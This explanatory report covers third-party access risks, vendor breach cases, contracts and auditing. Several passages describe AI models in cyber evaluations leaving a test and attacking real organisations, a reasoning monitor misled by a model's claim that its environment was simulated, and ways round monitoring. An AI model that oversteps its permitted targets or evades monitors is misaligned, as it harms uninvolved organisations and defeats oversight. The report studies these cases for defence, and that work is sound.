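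These sums assume that the retailer can easily reverse a suspension, which isn't always true. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's production account. According to Khanduri and De Arkland, Railway found the cause at 22:19 UTC and regained access to the account ten minutes later, but all its machines were still stopped and its disks inaccessible. InfoQ (2026) reports that Railway blamed an automated action that wrongly flagged the account, and that one customer made an emergency move to another cloud. Railway also complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details*.

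Railway had made a similar mistake three months earlier. A misconfigured rule in its own anti-abuse system shut down customers' legitimate programs, including databases, on about 3% of its fleet, according to Plushcap's *Incident Report* (2026). The retailer should test how long each path takes to restore before it lets software suspend that path. The software should also send the supplier the name of someone to call. An attacker could trigger alerts on purpose to knock out a service. For some paths, a temporary cap is safer than a full stop. For instance, software could limit the summarising service to 500 records a day, which leaves room for its normal 300.

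### Braintrust and its customers' keys

Braintrust, an AI evaluation company, stored its customers' keys for the AI providers they used. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, Braintrust found that hackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts and had probably been able to reach those keys. It locked the account, restricted related systems and replaced its own internal secrets. The next day, it emailed customers to recommend that they all replace any organisation-level provider keys they had used with Braintrust, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

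Braintrust had confirmed harm to one customer and was investigating usage spikes at three others, but it had to ask all its customers to act because it couldn't rule out that the hackers had copied the other keys. Customers had to cancel their keys with the AI provider themselves, because deleting a key from Braintrust's settings removes Braintrust's copy but doesn't stop the key from working.

One compromised account can create a lot of work for a supplier's customers. If 300 customers had each stored three keys, and each key took 40 minutes to replace and test, the work would take 600 hours in total. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool becomes a "credential warehouse". *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust planned to start recording who changed each key and when. That would help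 a customer with several administrators see which keys it had already replaced.

Railway's breach was much larger. Its engineers noticed the attacker on 20 October and removed them the next day. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, estimate that the attacker decrypted stored settings from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The attacker ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges on customers' AI keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

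A thief who stole a key from Braintrust would use it at the AI provider and might never touch the customer's own systems. The retailer's inventory should therefore also list the keys each supplier stores for it and the provider that accepts each one, so that staff can check the right usage report as soon as a warning arrives.

### Removing Mixpanel

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study activity on its website for API customers. In November 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about some of the site's users. It included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or API keys, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

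Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* states that the company detected a smishing campaign, an attack by fraudulent text message, on 8 November. OpenAI says Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI a copy of the affected dataset. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, reviewed the data, began notifying users and stopped using the company. It also started wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

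The theft happened entirely within Mixpanel's systems, so OpenAI's access logs could not have recorded it. Mixpanel had to examine its own login, session and export logs. Removing Mixpanel stopped new data from reaching it, but did not affect the copy the attacker already had.

An operator can reduce this risk by limiting what the supplier holds. The retailer's labelling firm, which receives 2,000 files a week, would have 52,000 after six months if it never deleted any, but never more than about 8,000 if it deleted each batch after four weeks. An analytics company may not need email addresses, since a random number for each user is enough to count visits.

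### Contract terms

The time limit for notifying the customer should start when the supplier first suspects unauthorised access to systems that hold the customer's data or keys. If it starts only when the supplier confirms the access, a slow investigation can delay the warning for weeks. Braintrust took a day to warn its customers, while Fireworks took three days to tell Uber about the first intrusion and nine to tell Notion about the second. It is reasonable to require a first message within 24 hours and daily updates after that. The first message may contain little more than the date and the systems involved. The retailer still needs its own alerts, because at the Sunday night rate a thief could copy 480,000 of its 500,000 customer records in 24 hours.

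The customer needs the supplier's logs within 24 hours, and also a copy of whatever data the attacker took. OpenAI could not review the exposed data until Mixpanel handed it over, which was 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the attack, according to OpenAI. The contract could require the supplier to provide the copy within five days.

The contract should let the retailer suspend access on reasonable suspicion, without having to prove a breach first or pay compensation if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the person on duty may hesitate over a penalty clause while someone copies the database. In return, suppliers can fairly ask for terms such as immediate notice and a review within two working days. The contract should also require the supplier to delete the retailer's data when the relationship ends and confirm the deletion in writing.

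The same duties have to apply to subcontractors. The second Fireworks intrusion started at a cloud provider that Fireworks used, and Notion had no obvious way to demand anything from that provider. If a subcontractor has 24 hours to warn the supplier, and the supplier has another 24 to warn the retailer, the warning can take two days to arrive, or three if there are four companies in the chain. The retailer could require subcontractors to report within 12 hours, or to warn the retailer directly when they hold its data.

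Contracts should also settle who pays for stolen AI usage, since the AI providers' own policies differ. iTnews reports that after the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunding customers, OpenAI reviewed claims case by case, and OpenRouter refused refunds under its terms. Railway promised to cover what the providers didn't, but other suppliers may not do so unless the contract requires it. DORA already requires financial firms in the EU to include some of these terms in their technology contracts.

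### TanStack and the evidence to keep

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. TanStack is a collection of free code for building websites. The malware stole credentials from developers' machines and build systems. The same attack reached Grafana Labs.

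Malware from the TanStack npm supply chain attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. The company found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or altered its software. The two devices had not yet received new settings that would have blocked the download.

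The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company delayed revoking the old Mac certificate because doing so immediately could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. Instead, it blocked new approvals of software signed with the certificate, gave Mac users until 12 June to update, and promised to revoke sooner if it saw misuse. Waiting was defensible here because the block already made a fake app much harder to run.

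OpenAI used TanStack and supplied its own customers, so those customers were two steps from the attack. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, argues that a customer's evidence file can start with the supplier's statement but should contain more. OpenAI can describe what happened on its systems, but a company that uses an AI system still has to document what the incident meant for its own systems. Sharma adds that not every supply-chain attack counts as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act.

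If 60 of the retailer's staff used OpenAI's Mac apps, the file should contain the notice, a list of their computers and the date each one received the update. It should also record whether the retailer's own developers had installed any of the 84 malicious versions, which they can check in the files that list a program's exact components. If they had, the file should also contain a list of the replaced secrets, tests showing that the old ones no longer work and the results of the search for onward use.

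The retailer should keep a dated copy of every version of the supplier's notice, because first accounts often change. OpenAI amended its Mixpanel notice three weeks later to add some ChatGPT users, and LiteLLM marked parts of its early updates as inaccurate. Secondary reports can also differ from the supplier's notice. Sharma gives the deadline for the Mac update as 26 June, two weeks later than the deadline in OpenAI's notice of 13 May. A saved copy would show which deadline the retailer's staff were following.

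The file should record each decision to suspend a connection, restore it or leave it unchanged, along with who made the decision, when and why. If the retailer searched its logs and found nothing, the file should also record which logs and dates the search covered, so that staff can extend the search if the supplier later reports that the breach began earlier.

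## When the third party can reach an unreleased or restricted model

If a supplier misuses its access to the retailer's systems, the harm falls mostly on the retailer and its customers. A company that develops the most capable AI models also has to consider harm to people who have never dealt with it, because someone could misuse or steal a model. It also has to give many outsiders access. Contractors rate the model's answers, evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, cloud companies host it, and selected partners try it before release.

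An outsider could use a model without permission, collect enough of its answers to train an imitation, or steal its weights (the numbers learned in training). The developer can cancel a stolen access key, but a thief who has the weights can keep running the model without the developer's safeguards or logs. Outsiders also often work with weaker safeguards than the public does. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can break into a network needs a version that doesn't refuse to try.

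### The Claude Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access to only a small group of companies, because hackers could exploit the model's skill at finding software flaws. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The story relied on documents and an unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

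A longer extract of the story, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, describes how the group got access. One member had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through contract work. A data breach at the AI training company Mercor had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of earlier models, and the group used it to guess the new model's location. To avoid detection, they asked the model for things like simple websites and stayed away from hacking. The person claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

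Attackers had entered Mercor through a compromise of LiteLLM earlier in the year. They allegedly took about 4 TB of data, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article blames the Mercor breach for the one at Anthropic, which probably gives it too much weight. The leaked format showed the group where to look, but knowing a model's location does not by itself grant access to it. If the contractor's permission had covered only named models, the group's request would have been refused even if it had guessed the location correctly.

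On 22 April, Anthropic told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had not detected a breach beyond that environment or any compromise of its own systems. The details about the contractor, the guess and Mercor still come only from Bloomberg's source.

Anthropic gave more detail on 14 August in a report on the risks from its models. An outside tip in April had led it to a handful of workers at data-labelling firms who had obtained an API key through a software flaw and called models that their assignments did not cover. The flaw was in a data collection platform, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The workers could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the classifiers (screening software) that block help with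 biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, since the month, the use of a vendor's access and the two-week period all fit. But the accounts differ on the method, and neither summary of the August report links them. In both, Anthropic learned of the access from someone outside the company. The ninety-minute response was fast, but it began after two weeks of exposure.

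The group was building websites, so looking for harmful requests would not have helped much. In its September misuse report, which covers cyber cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on its Mythos models. That fits the group's claim that it was only curious. It also shows the limits of reviewing content, because the group's offence was using the model at all. To detect such use, a developer has to check each credential against the list of models its holder may call.

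### Contractors whose traffic left no flags

The August report also disclosed a larger gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with Anthropic's models, and the biological-weapons classifiers blocked none of them. According to The Next Web, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted help with such weapons.

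Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the transcripts. It had a Claude model review every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors were supposed to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is a good argument for keeping full text on the riskiest access paths, since all 133 million exchanges would have looked ordinary from metadata alone.

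Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not counted the feedback platforms as a source of risk. An inventory of access paths would have made the platforms harder to overlook, but it would not have revealed the wrong setting. To detect that kind of error, a developer can send a harmless test prompt, written to trigger the classifier, through every outside path once a month and check that a flag arrives. This test would have cut the gap from eleven months to about one.

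### Who answers for an environment that a supplier runs

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their models had caused harm from inside a supplier's systems. Irregular, a security company, runs exercises in which unreleased models attack simulated networks, to help developers measure how dangerous the models are. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment had a live connection. In a few runs, the models broke into real organisations' systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Models from OpenAI and Meta did the same while Irregular was testing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

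Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had escaped a test. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest known case had by then gone unnoticed for about three months. While collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for even longer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

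Responsibility is hard to divide because each company held part of the evidence. Irregular controlled the network and could have seen the connections. Anthropic had written the instructions and could read what its models were doing. In its July account, Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the internet access beforehand, monitored the runs live and read the logs more carefully. It decided to handle the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That seems right for a developer, since the organisations its models attacked had no contract with either company to protect them.

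In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, the supplier, promises to document each exercise's setup more clearly and explains why the logs are hard to monitor. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Because the task is to attack, the logs are also full of attacks, and ordinary security tools flag nearly everything.

Harmful runs were rare in Anthropic's first review, which found six among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of those transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. A much simpler check is possible when the environment is supposed to be sealed. Software can raise an alert on any connection to a public internet address without understanding the exercise, because such a connection breaks the rules whatever the model is trying to do.

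That check doesn't work if the evaluator needs internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in tests that began on 25 July, and models again went beyond the agreed targets. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). Detecting the problem within three days is far better than taking months, but AISI didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, which is slow compared with the 24-hour notice a supplier contract could require.

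One supplier's mistake can affect several developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. A developer's contract should therefore require the supplier to warn the developer when another customer finds a problem in the same environment, even if the supplier can't name that customer.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced new practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

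- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- API keys stay outside the environment.
- Before the real runs, the evaluator checks whether the model can escape and whether the exercise has a solution.
- Each prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries.
- A live monitor, which knows those limits, ends a run that breaks them and alerts a person.

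Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has resumed outside cyber evaluations under the new practices and is preparing similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5, a later model, without cyber safeguards. The announcement describes commitments by the evaluators, but no inspection by Anthropic to confirm that they keep them. A developer could partly check these commitments by asking for the result of the network check before activating the key for each evaluation.

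The type of live monitor also matters. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that reviewed a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A network log contains no such argument, so a developer should probably rely on network logs first and use the reasoning to investigate.

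### The rules that apply to developers

AIUC-1 covers companies that deploy agents. Texts for developers of the most capable models focus on protecting weights, and most mention third parties only briefly.

| Text | Status | What it asks about outsiders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Background checks on "employees and contractors" who could reach unreleased weights; access reviews at least every six months | Contractors who can only send prompts |
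| RAND's security levels (2024) | Advice | Fewer people with access to weights, and a programme against insider threats | Use of a model without theft |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | The company's own policy | Under "third-party environments", a record of how models there meet its security standard | How to monitor the partner |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 | The wording, until the standards appear |

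The EU Code's security commitment aims to prevent unauthorised access as well as theft. Its detailed measures mostly concern weights, including a register of every place where a developer stores them and a rule limiting access to the people and software that need it. These measures cover a cloud host that stores the weights, but a contractor with a feedback account never handles the weights, so a developer could follow the measures and still miss a case like Mythos Preview.

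RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses these levels in its security recommendations, so it has much the same focus.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's current measures include requiring two people to approve access to weights, rejecting sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, and capping how fast data can leave. The company does not claim that these measures would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The cap helps protect weights because they are large. Copying a 1 TB file at 1 MB a second would take almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But a page of text from the model is only a few kilobytes, so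 the cap would not stop a contractor from using the model without permission.

The newest rules have not been written yet. The White House accord dates from September 2026, but its deadlines came later. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls follow in January, and they would be a natural place to require a list of every outsider who can call an unreleased model and a log of what each one calls.

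### Evaluators who need access and confidentiality

Outside testing depends on deep access. Under the EU Code, signatories give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, to the versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning. After working with US and British government testers, Anthropic concluded that such partnerships work best when the technical teams cooperate closely. METR, the evaluation group, has even broader access in its review of Anthropic. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

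Evaluators have good reasons to dislike monitoring. A developer that logs their prompts can see their test questions, and a test loses value once the model has learned the answers. Suppose a model would get 40% of 500 secret questions right. If the developer trained it on logs that revealed the answers to 100 of them, the score would rise to 52% without any improvement in ability. The developer can also see an embarrassing finding before the evaluator has checked it. Evaluators often depend on the developer for access, and some for income, so under monitoring they may avoid tests that would annoy the developer.

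Developers have good reasons to monitor anyway. Evaluators' keys give access to the most dangerous versions of a model, which makes them worth stealing, and someone has already stolen one from METR. The person in Bloomberg's story gained access through evaluation work. In the Irregular case, an evaluator acting in good faith did not know what was happening in its own environment.

Several arrangements would reduce the conflict. The EU Code lets signatories store and analyse independent evaluators' results only to assess and reduce serious risks. Signatories may not train on the tests without the evaluator's express permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. Under the practices of 31 August, the evaluator runs the live monitor itself, so it can stop a run without showing the developer every prompt. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share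 transcripts after an incident. OpenAI promised to review how it sets scope, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions and notification for outside tests.

The developer could log metadata for every evaluator, including the key, model, source address and volume, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts. If an alert goes off, the evaluator hands over the transcripts for that key and period. The developer could detect a stolen key or a call to the wrong model from the metadata, without seeing the questions. The evaluator has to watch its own staff, because the metadata would not reveal an employee who asked a few dangerous questions during an approved test.

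This division still requires the evaluator to trust the developer, because the prompts pass through the developer's computers. An evaluator with very sensitive questions could run the model on its own machines instead, but then it would hold a copy of the weights and need security strong enough to protect it.

Evaluators sometimes also learn about weaknesses in the developer's security. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. ai.rud.is reports that the public version of the August report leaves out specific ways to disable the monitoring. Withholding these methods is sensible while they still work, but it means only the evaluator and the developer can judge how serious they are.

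### Customers who copy a model through its API

Customers can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training their own model on them. This is called distillation. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but they usually forbid customers to do it.

In February 2026, Anthropic described campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. Anthropic caught one campaign, by MiniMax, while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

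The average account in these campaigns made only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore miss most of the copying or block many honest customers. Instead, the developer has to find accounts that are working together. Signs of this include shared payment details, similar prompts, matching hours of activity, and a sudden joint move to a new model. Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, a university class might open 200 accounts in one afternoon and ask the same questions. The developer should look for several signs before it closes accounts.

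A small campaign is harder still to find. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts copying as a successful attack once the copier has roughly 10,000 transcripts that make its model measurably better at coding, hacking or biology. If each exchange counts as one transcript, 15 accounts could collect that many in a month with about 22 exchanges a day each. The 16 million exchanges in the published campaigns were about 1,600 times that threshold, so those campaigns may be weak evidence of how well a developer can detect small ones.

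Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For its Fable 5 model, a smaller model also rewrites the short passages between tool calls. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to evade them.

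A developer can connect requests over time only if it keeps them, and some customers pay for a service that keeps nothing. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. It argues that hacking campaigns and weapons work often look harmless one request at a time. It also reports several attacks in which someone used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer, and which it caught only by looking across many requests. Customers in regulated industries may still object to a supplier storing their prompts for a month. A developer could instead keep metadata for everyone and full text only for accounts that show signs of copying or misuse, but it would then have no text from before the first sign.

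## Auditing the control and reading a certificate

Suppose the retailer has a sensible rule that alerts a named employee if its labelling firm downloads files on any day but Monday. If that employee left in June and nobody changed the alert address until a week before a December audit, the auditor would find the rule working, even though for about six months nobody would have seen an alert.

Judging the control means answering three questions: whether its design would catch the misuse that matters, whether it is running now, and whether it ran all year. A yes to one is weak evidence for the others. For example, Uber's alerts were on when someone misused Fireworks AI's credentials, but none of them fired.

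Accountants already separate these questions in SOC 2 reports. A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to twelve months according to Fini, which sells AI customer service agents. A buyer who receives a SOC 2 report should check the type first.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

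NIST's SP 800-53A, the guide for assessing SP 800-53 controls, gives assessors three methods: examining documents, settings and records; interviewing staff; and testing safeguards by operating them and comparing the actual and expected results. The guide breaks each control into statements that the assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". AC-2(12), the control on unusual account use, requires an organisation to monitor accounts for the kinds of unusual use it has defined and report them to the people it has named. An organisation that never defined unusual use can't satisfy this requirement, however good its software is.

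Examination is the best way to judge the design. The assessor can export the retailer's live OAuth grants, API keys, cloud roles and tool connections, and match them to the 40 entries in its inventory. Suppose 38 of the 43 live paths match an entry. The five unlisted paths are the serious problem, because nobody has recorded their expected use, so no alert can compare activity with it. The two entries without a live path do little harm, though they suggest that nobody reviews the list.

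The assessor should interview the people who do the work, one at a time and without their manager, to learn about habits that nobody writes down. The person on duty at weekends might admit to closing the translation tool's alerts unread because they have always been false. The assessor can then check how long those alerts stayed open. If most were closed within 20 seconds, staff are not monitoring the tool, even though the alerts are running.

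Tests give the best evidence that the control works now. The assessor can make a call with a known key and look for the record, request a file outside a supplier's permitted area, or cancel a spare token and time how long it keeps working. Each test covers only one path on one day, so answering the third question still requires records from the rest of the year.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's steps for auditors

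The closest match to this control in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is a step on application security. Auditors check whether the customer collects, centralises and reviews logs of its access to providers' APIs. They also review past cases of API abuse or leaked credentials and how the customer changed its policies afterwards. Another step covers AI services that staff use without approval, and at the retailer it could uncover the free delivery-date server.

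The same guidelines warn against relying only on a provider's audits and direct auditors to confirm that the people who manage the AI systems don't influence the assessment. At the retailer, the head of security runs the monitoring, so someone else should hire the assessor and receive the findings.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) are stricter about proof. For each problem an audit finds, auditors look for a plan with dates, an owner, a status and evidence of completion, and check that someone verified the fix after it went live. They also look for records of who used sensitive deployment credentials. If the company relies on a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report, they check whether its scope included AI-specific risks.

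An auditor could apply the Alliance's step on model providers' cloud logs to outsiders by choosing one contractor's account and checking in the logs which models it called. At Anthropic, this might have exposed the labelling workers who were calling models outside their assignments.

Many of these steps check that a procedure exists but set no standard for how well it works. The step on API logs specifies no interval or sample size, so a lenient auditor could accept one log entry and a manager's assurance. A stricter auditor would pick four weeks from the past year and ask who read the logs in each, what they found and what they did about it.

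### Strong and weak evidence

| What the assessor wants to know | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the inventory cover every path? | The assessor's own export of live grants, keys and roles, matched to the entries | A spreadsheet with a recent date |
| Does the log record what outsiders do? | A known test call and the record it produced | A screenshot of the logging setting |
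| Does anyone deal with the alerts? | Every alert of the year, with its time, owner and outcome | An alert policy |
| Can staff cut off a supplier? | A timed revocation, after which the old credential returned an error | An incident plan |
| Did the monitoring run all year? | A count of log records for every day | A manager's statement |

A screenshot shows one setting at one moment. The company under audit chooses which screen to capture, and the screenshot might come from a test system. A policy records what the company intends to do. The items in the middle column are stronger evidence because any of them could have revealed a failure. For example, the export might have contained an unlisted key, or the old credential might have kept working, as LiteLLM's master key did for months.

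A year without alerts is also a warning sign. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the retailer should get about three a week, so the rules were probably switched off or far too loose.

An agent's own account of why it called a tool is also weak evidence. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, points out that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. AIUC recommends relying on records of tool calls, the permissions the agent used, human approvals and the resulting actions. An auditor can check these records against a second system, such as the supplier's log.

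### A harmless test with a supplier's help

The most direct way to test whether anyone is monitoring access is to arrange with a supplier for it to depart from its normal use, then time the response. The labelling firm is a good candidate because it follows a regular pattern, downloading 2,000 files each Monday. The retailer could put 200 made-up files in the firm's storage area and ask it to download them on a Wednesday evening.

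Both companies should agree in writing on the files, the range of dates and a way to stop the test. Only the assessor, one manager at the retailer and one contact at the firm should know the exact time. The made-up files must stay off the retailer's list of decoys, because a decoy alert would keep the test from showing whether anyone notices an unusual day.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the start |
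|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The firm starts downloading the made-up files | 0 |
| 21:02 | The first record reaches the log | 2 |
| 21:05 | An alert goes off | 5 |
| 21:27 | The person on duty opens it | 27 |
| 21:42 | The owner still can't explain it, so the team treats it as real | 42 |
| 21:48 | The storage area refuses the firm's requests | 48 |

At 100 files a minute, a thief would have copied 4,800 files in those 48 minutes, or 60% of the area's maximum of 8,000. Detection took five minutes, and another 22 passed before anyone opened the alert. Having the alert ring the duty phone might save 20 minutes, whereas a better detection rule could save at most five.

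If nobody has noticed the download after a day, the assessor should end the test and work out which part failed. The log may not have recorded the download, there may have been no rule covering it, or someone may have ignored the alert.

In this test, the retailer can let the team actually cut off the firm's access, since the firm doesn't need it again until Monday. On a busier path, such as the live model key, the informed manager should step in just before the cut-off and record the time. The assessor can then test revocation on a spare key.

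One successful test is weak evidence, because monitoring that missed half of all such departures would still pass a single test half the time. The retailer can learn more by testing a different kind of path each quarter, such as a contractor's login on a Sunday or a key used from an unfamiliar address. These tests don't cover a thief who copies the supplier's normal pattern exactly.

### How much a sample can show

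Auditors rarely read every record. Suppose the retailer's assessor picks 25 of the year's alerts at random and finds that staff investigated all 25 properly. If *p* is the share of all alerts that staff mishandled, the chance of drawing 25 that they handled properly is about (1 − *p*)²⁵. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%, but can't rule out a rate of 8% or 10%.

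To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, an assessor needs to check 59 items and find no failures. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. In a sample of 25, finding one failure instead of none raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 11% to about 18%.

The retailer has only about 150 alerts a year, which tightens the limit a little, but a clean sample of 25 is still compatible with 15 mishandled alerts. The greater worry is that one of those could be a real theft and the assessor would miss it, since a random sample of 25 has a five-in-six chance of missing any particular alert. Reading all 150 would take twelve and a half hours at five minutes each. If that is too long, the assessor can first search the whole list for alerts that were closed within a minute or have no recorded outcome.

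An auditor has no good reason to sample the 40 access paths. If one path has no logging, a random sample of 25 has a 37.5% chance of missing it. At 20 minutes per path, checking all 40 takes about 13 hours instead of a little over eight.

Samples of days need a different approach, because failures often last for weeks. Suppose the retailer's logging stopped for 14 days in a row. An assessor who checked 25 random days of the year would have about a 36% chance of missing the gap. Checking every 14th day takes about the same effort and can't miss a gap that long. Better still, software can count the records for every day and list the days with suspiciously few.

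This arithmetic doesn't hold if the company chooses the sample. If the head of security picks 25 alerts, they show only that the company can find 25 good examples.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

For an AIUC-1 certificate, an accredited outside firm assesses the controls, while AIUC tests the agent and decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman became the first such auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). Others include BSI, the British standards body, which offers what its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the operational controls audit.

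The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the company keeps up its quarterly technical tests. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, certification typically takes 4 to 10 weeks. A company could switch on its third-party logging in March and hold a certificate by May. Its auditor could judge the design and see the log running, but would not have a year of records to examine. A buyer should ask what period the auditor's log samples covered.

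A certificate's scope can be much narrower than the announcement suggests. KPMG (2026) described itself as the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification, but the certificate covers one of its products, the aIQ Capture platform. That product went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to plant hidden instructions. The voice company ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). These tests don't cover the monitoring of suppliers, so a buyer can't use either number to judge it.

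A newer product may help show whether the monitoring ran all year. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched an assessment combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 in October 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. If the SOC 2 part is a Type II report and includes suppliers' connections, it could show that the monitoring ran for months. A buyer has to check both points, since a combined report could still leave those connections out.

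### Three criticisms and AIUC's answers

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, is concerned that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which of their products qualify and which of those to put forward. They also have discretion over which tools, data flows and settings the audit covers. This could matter a great deal for third-party access, because a company might certify an agent with two suppliers and leave out another with 40 access paths.

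AIUC has since answered part of this. In its July submission, it proposed that the Financial Stability Board's glossary define an agent as AI software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It also proposed a separate term, "agentic system", for everything around the agent, which may include tools, credentials, permissions and other agents. But AIUC-1's own requirements still don't contain these definitions.

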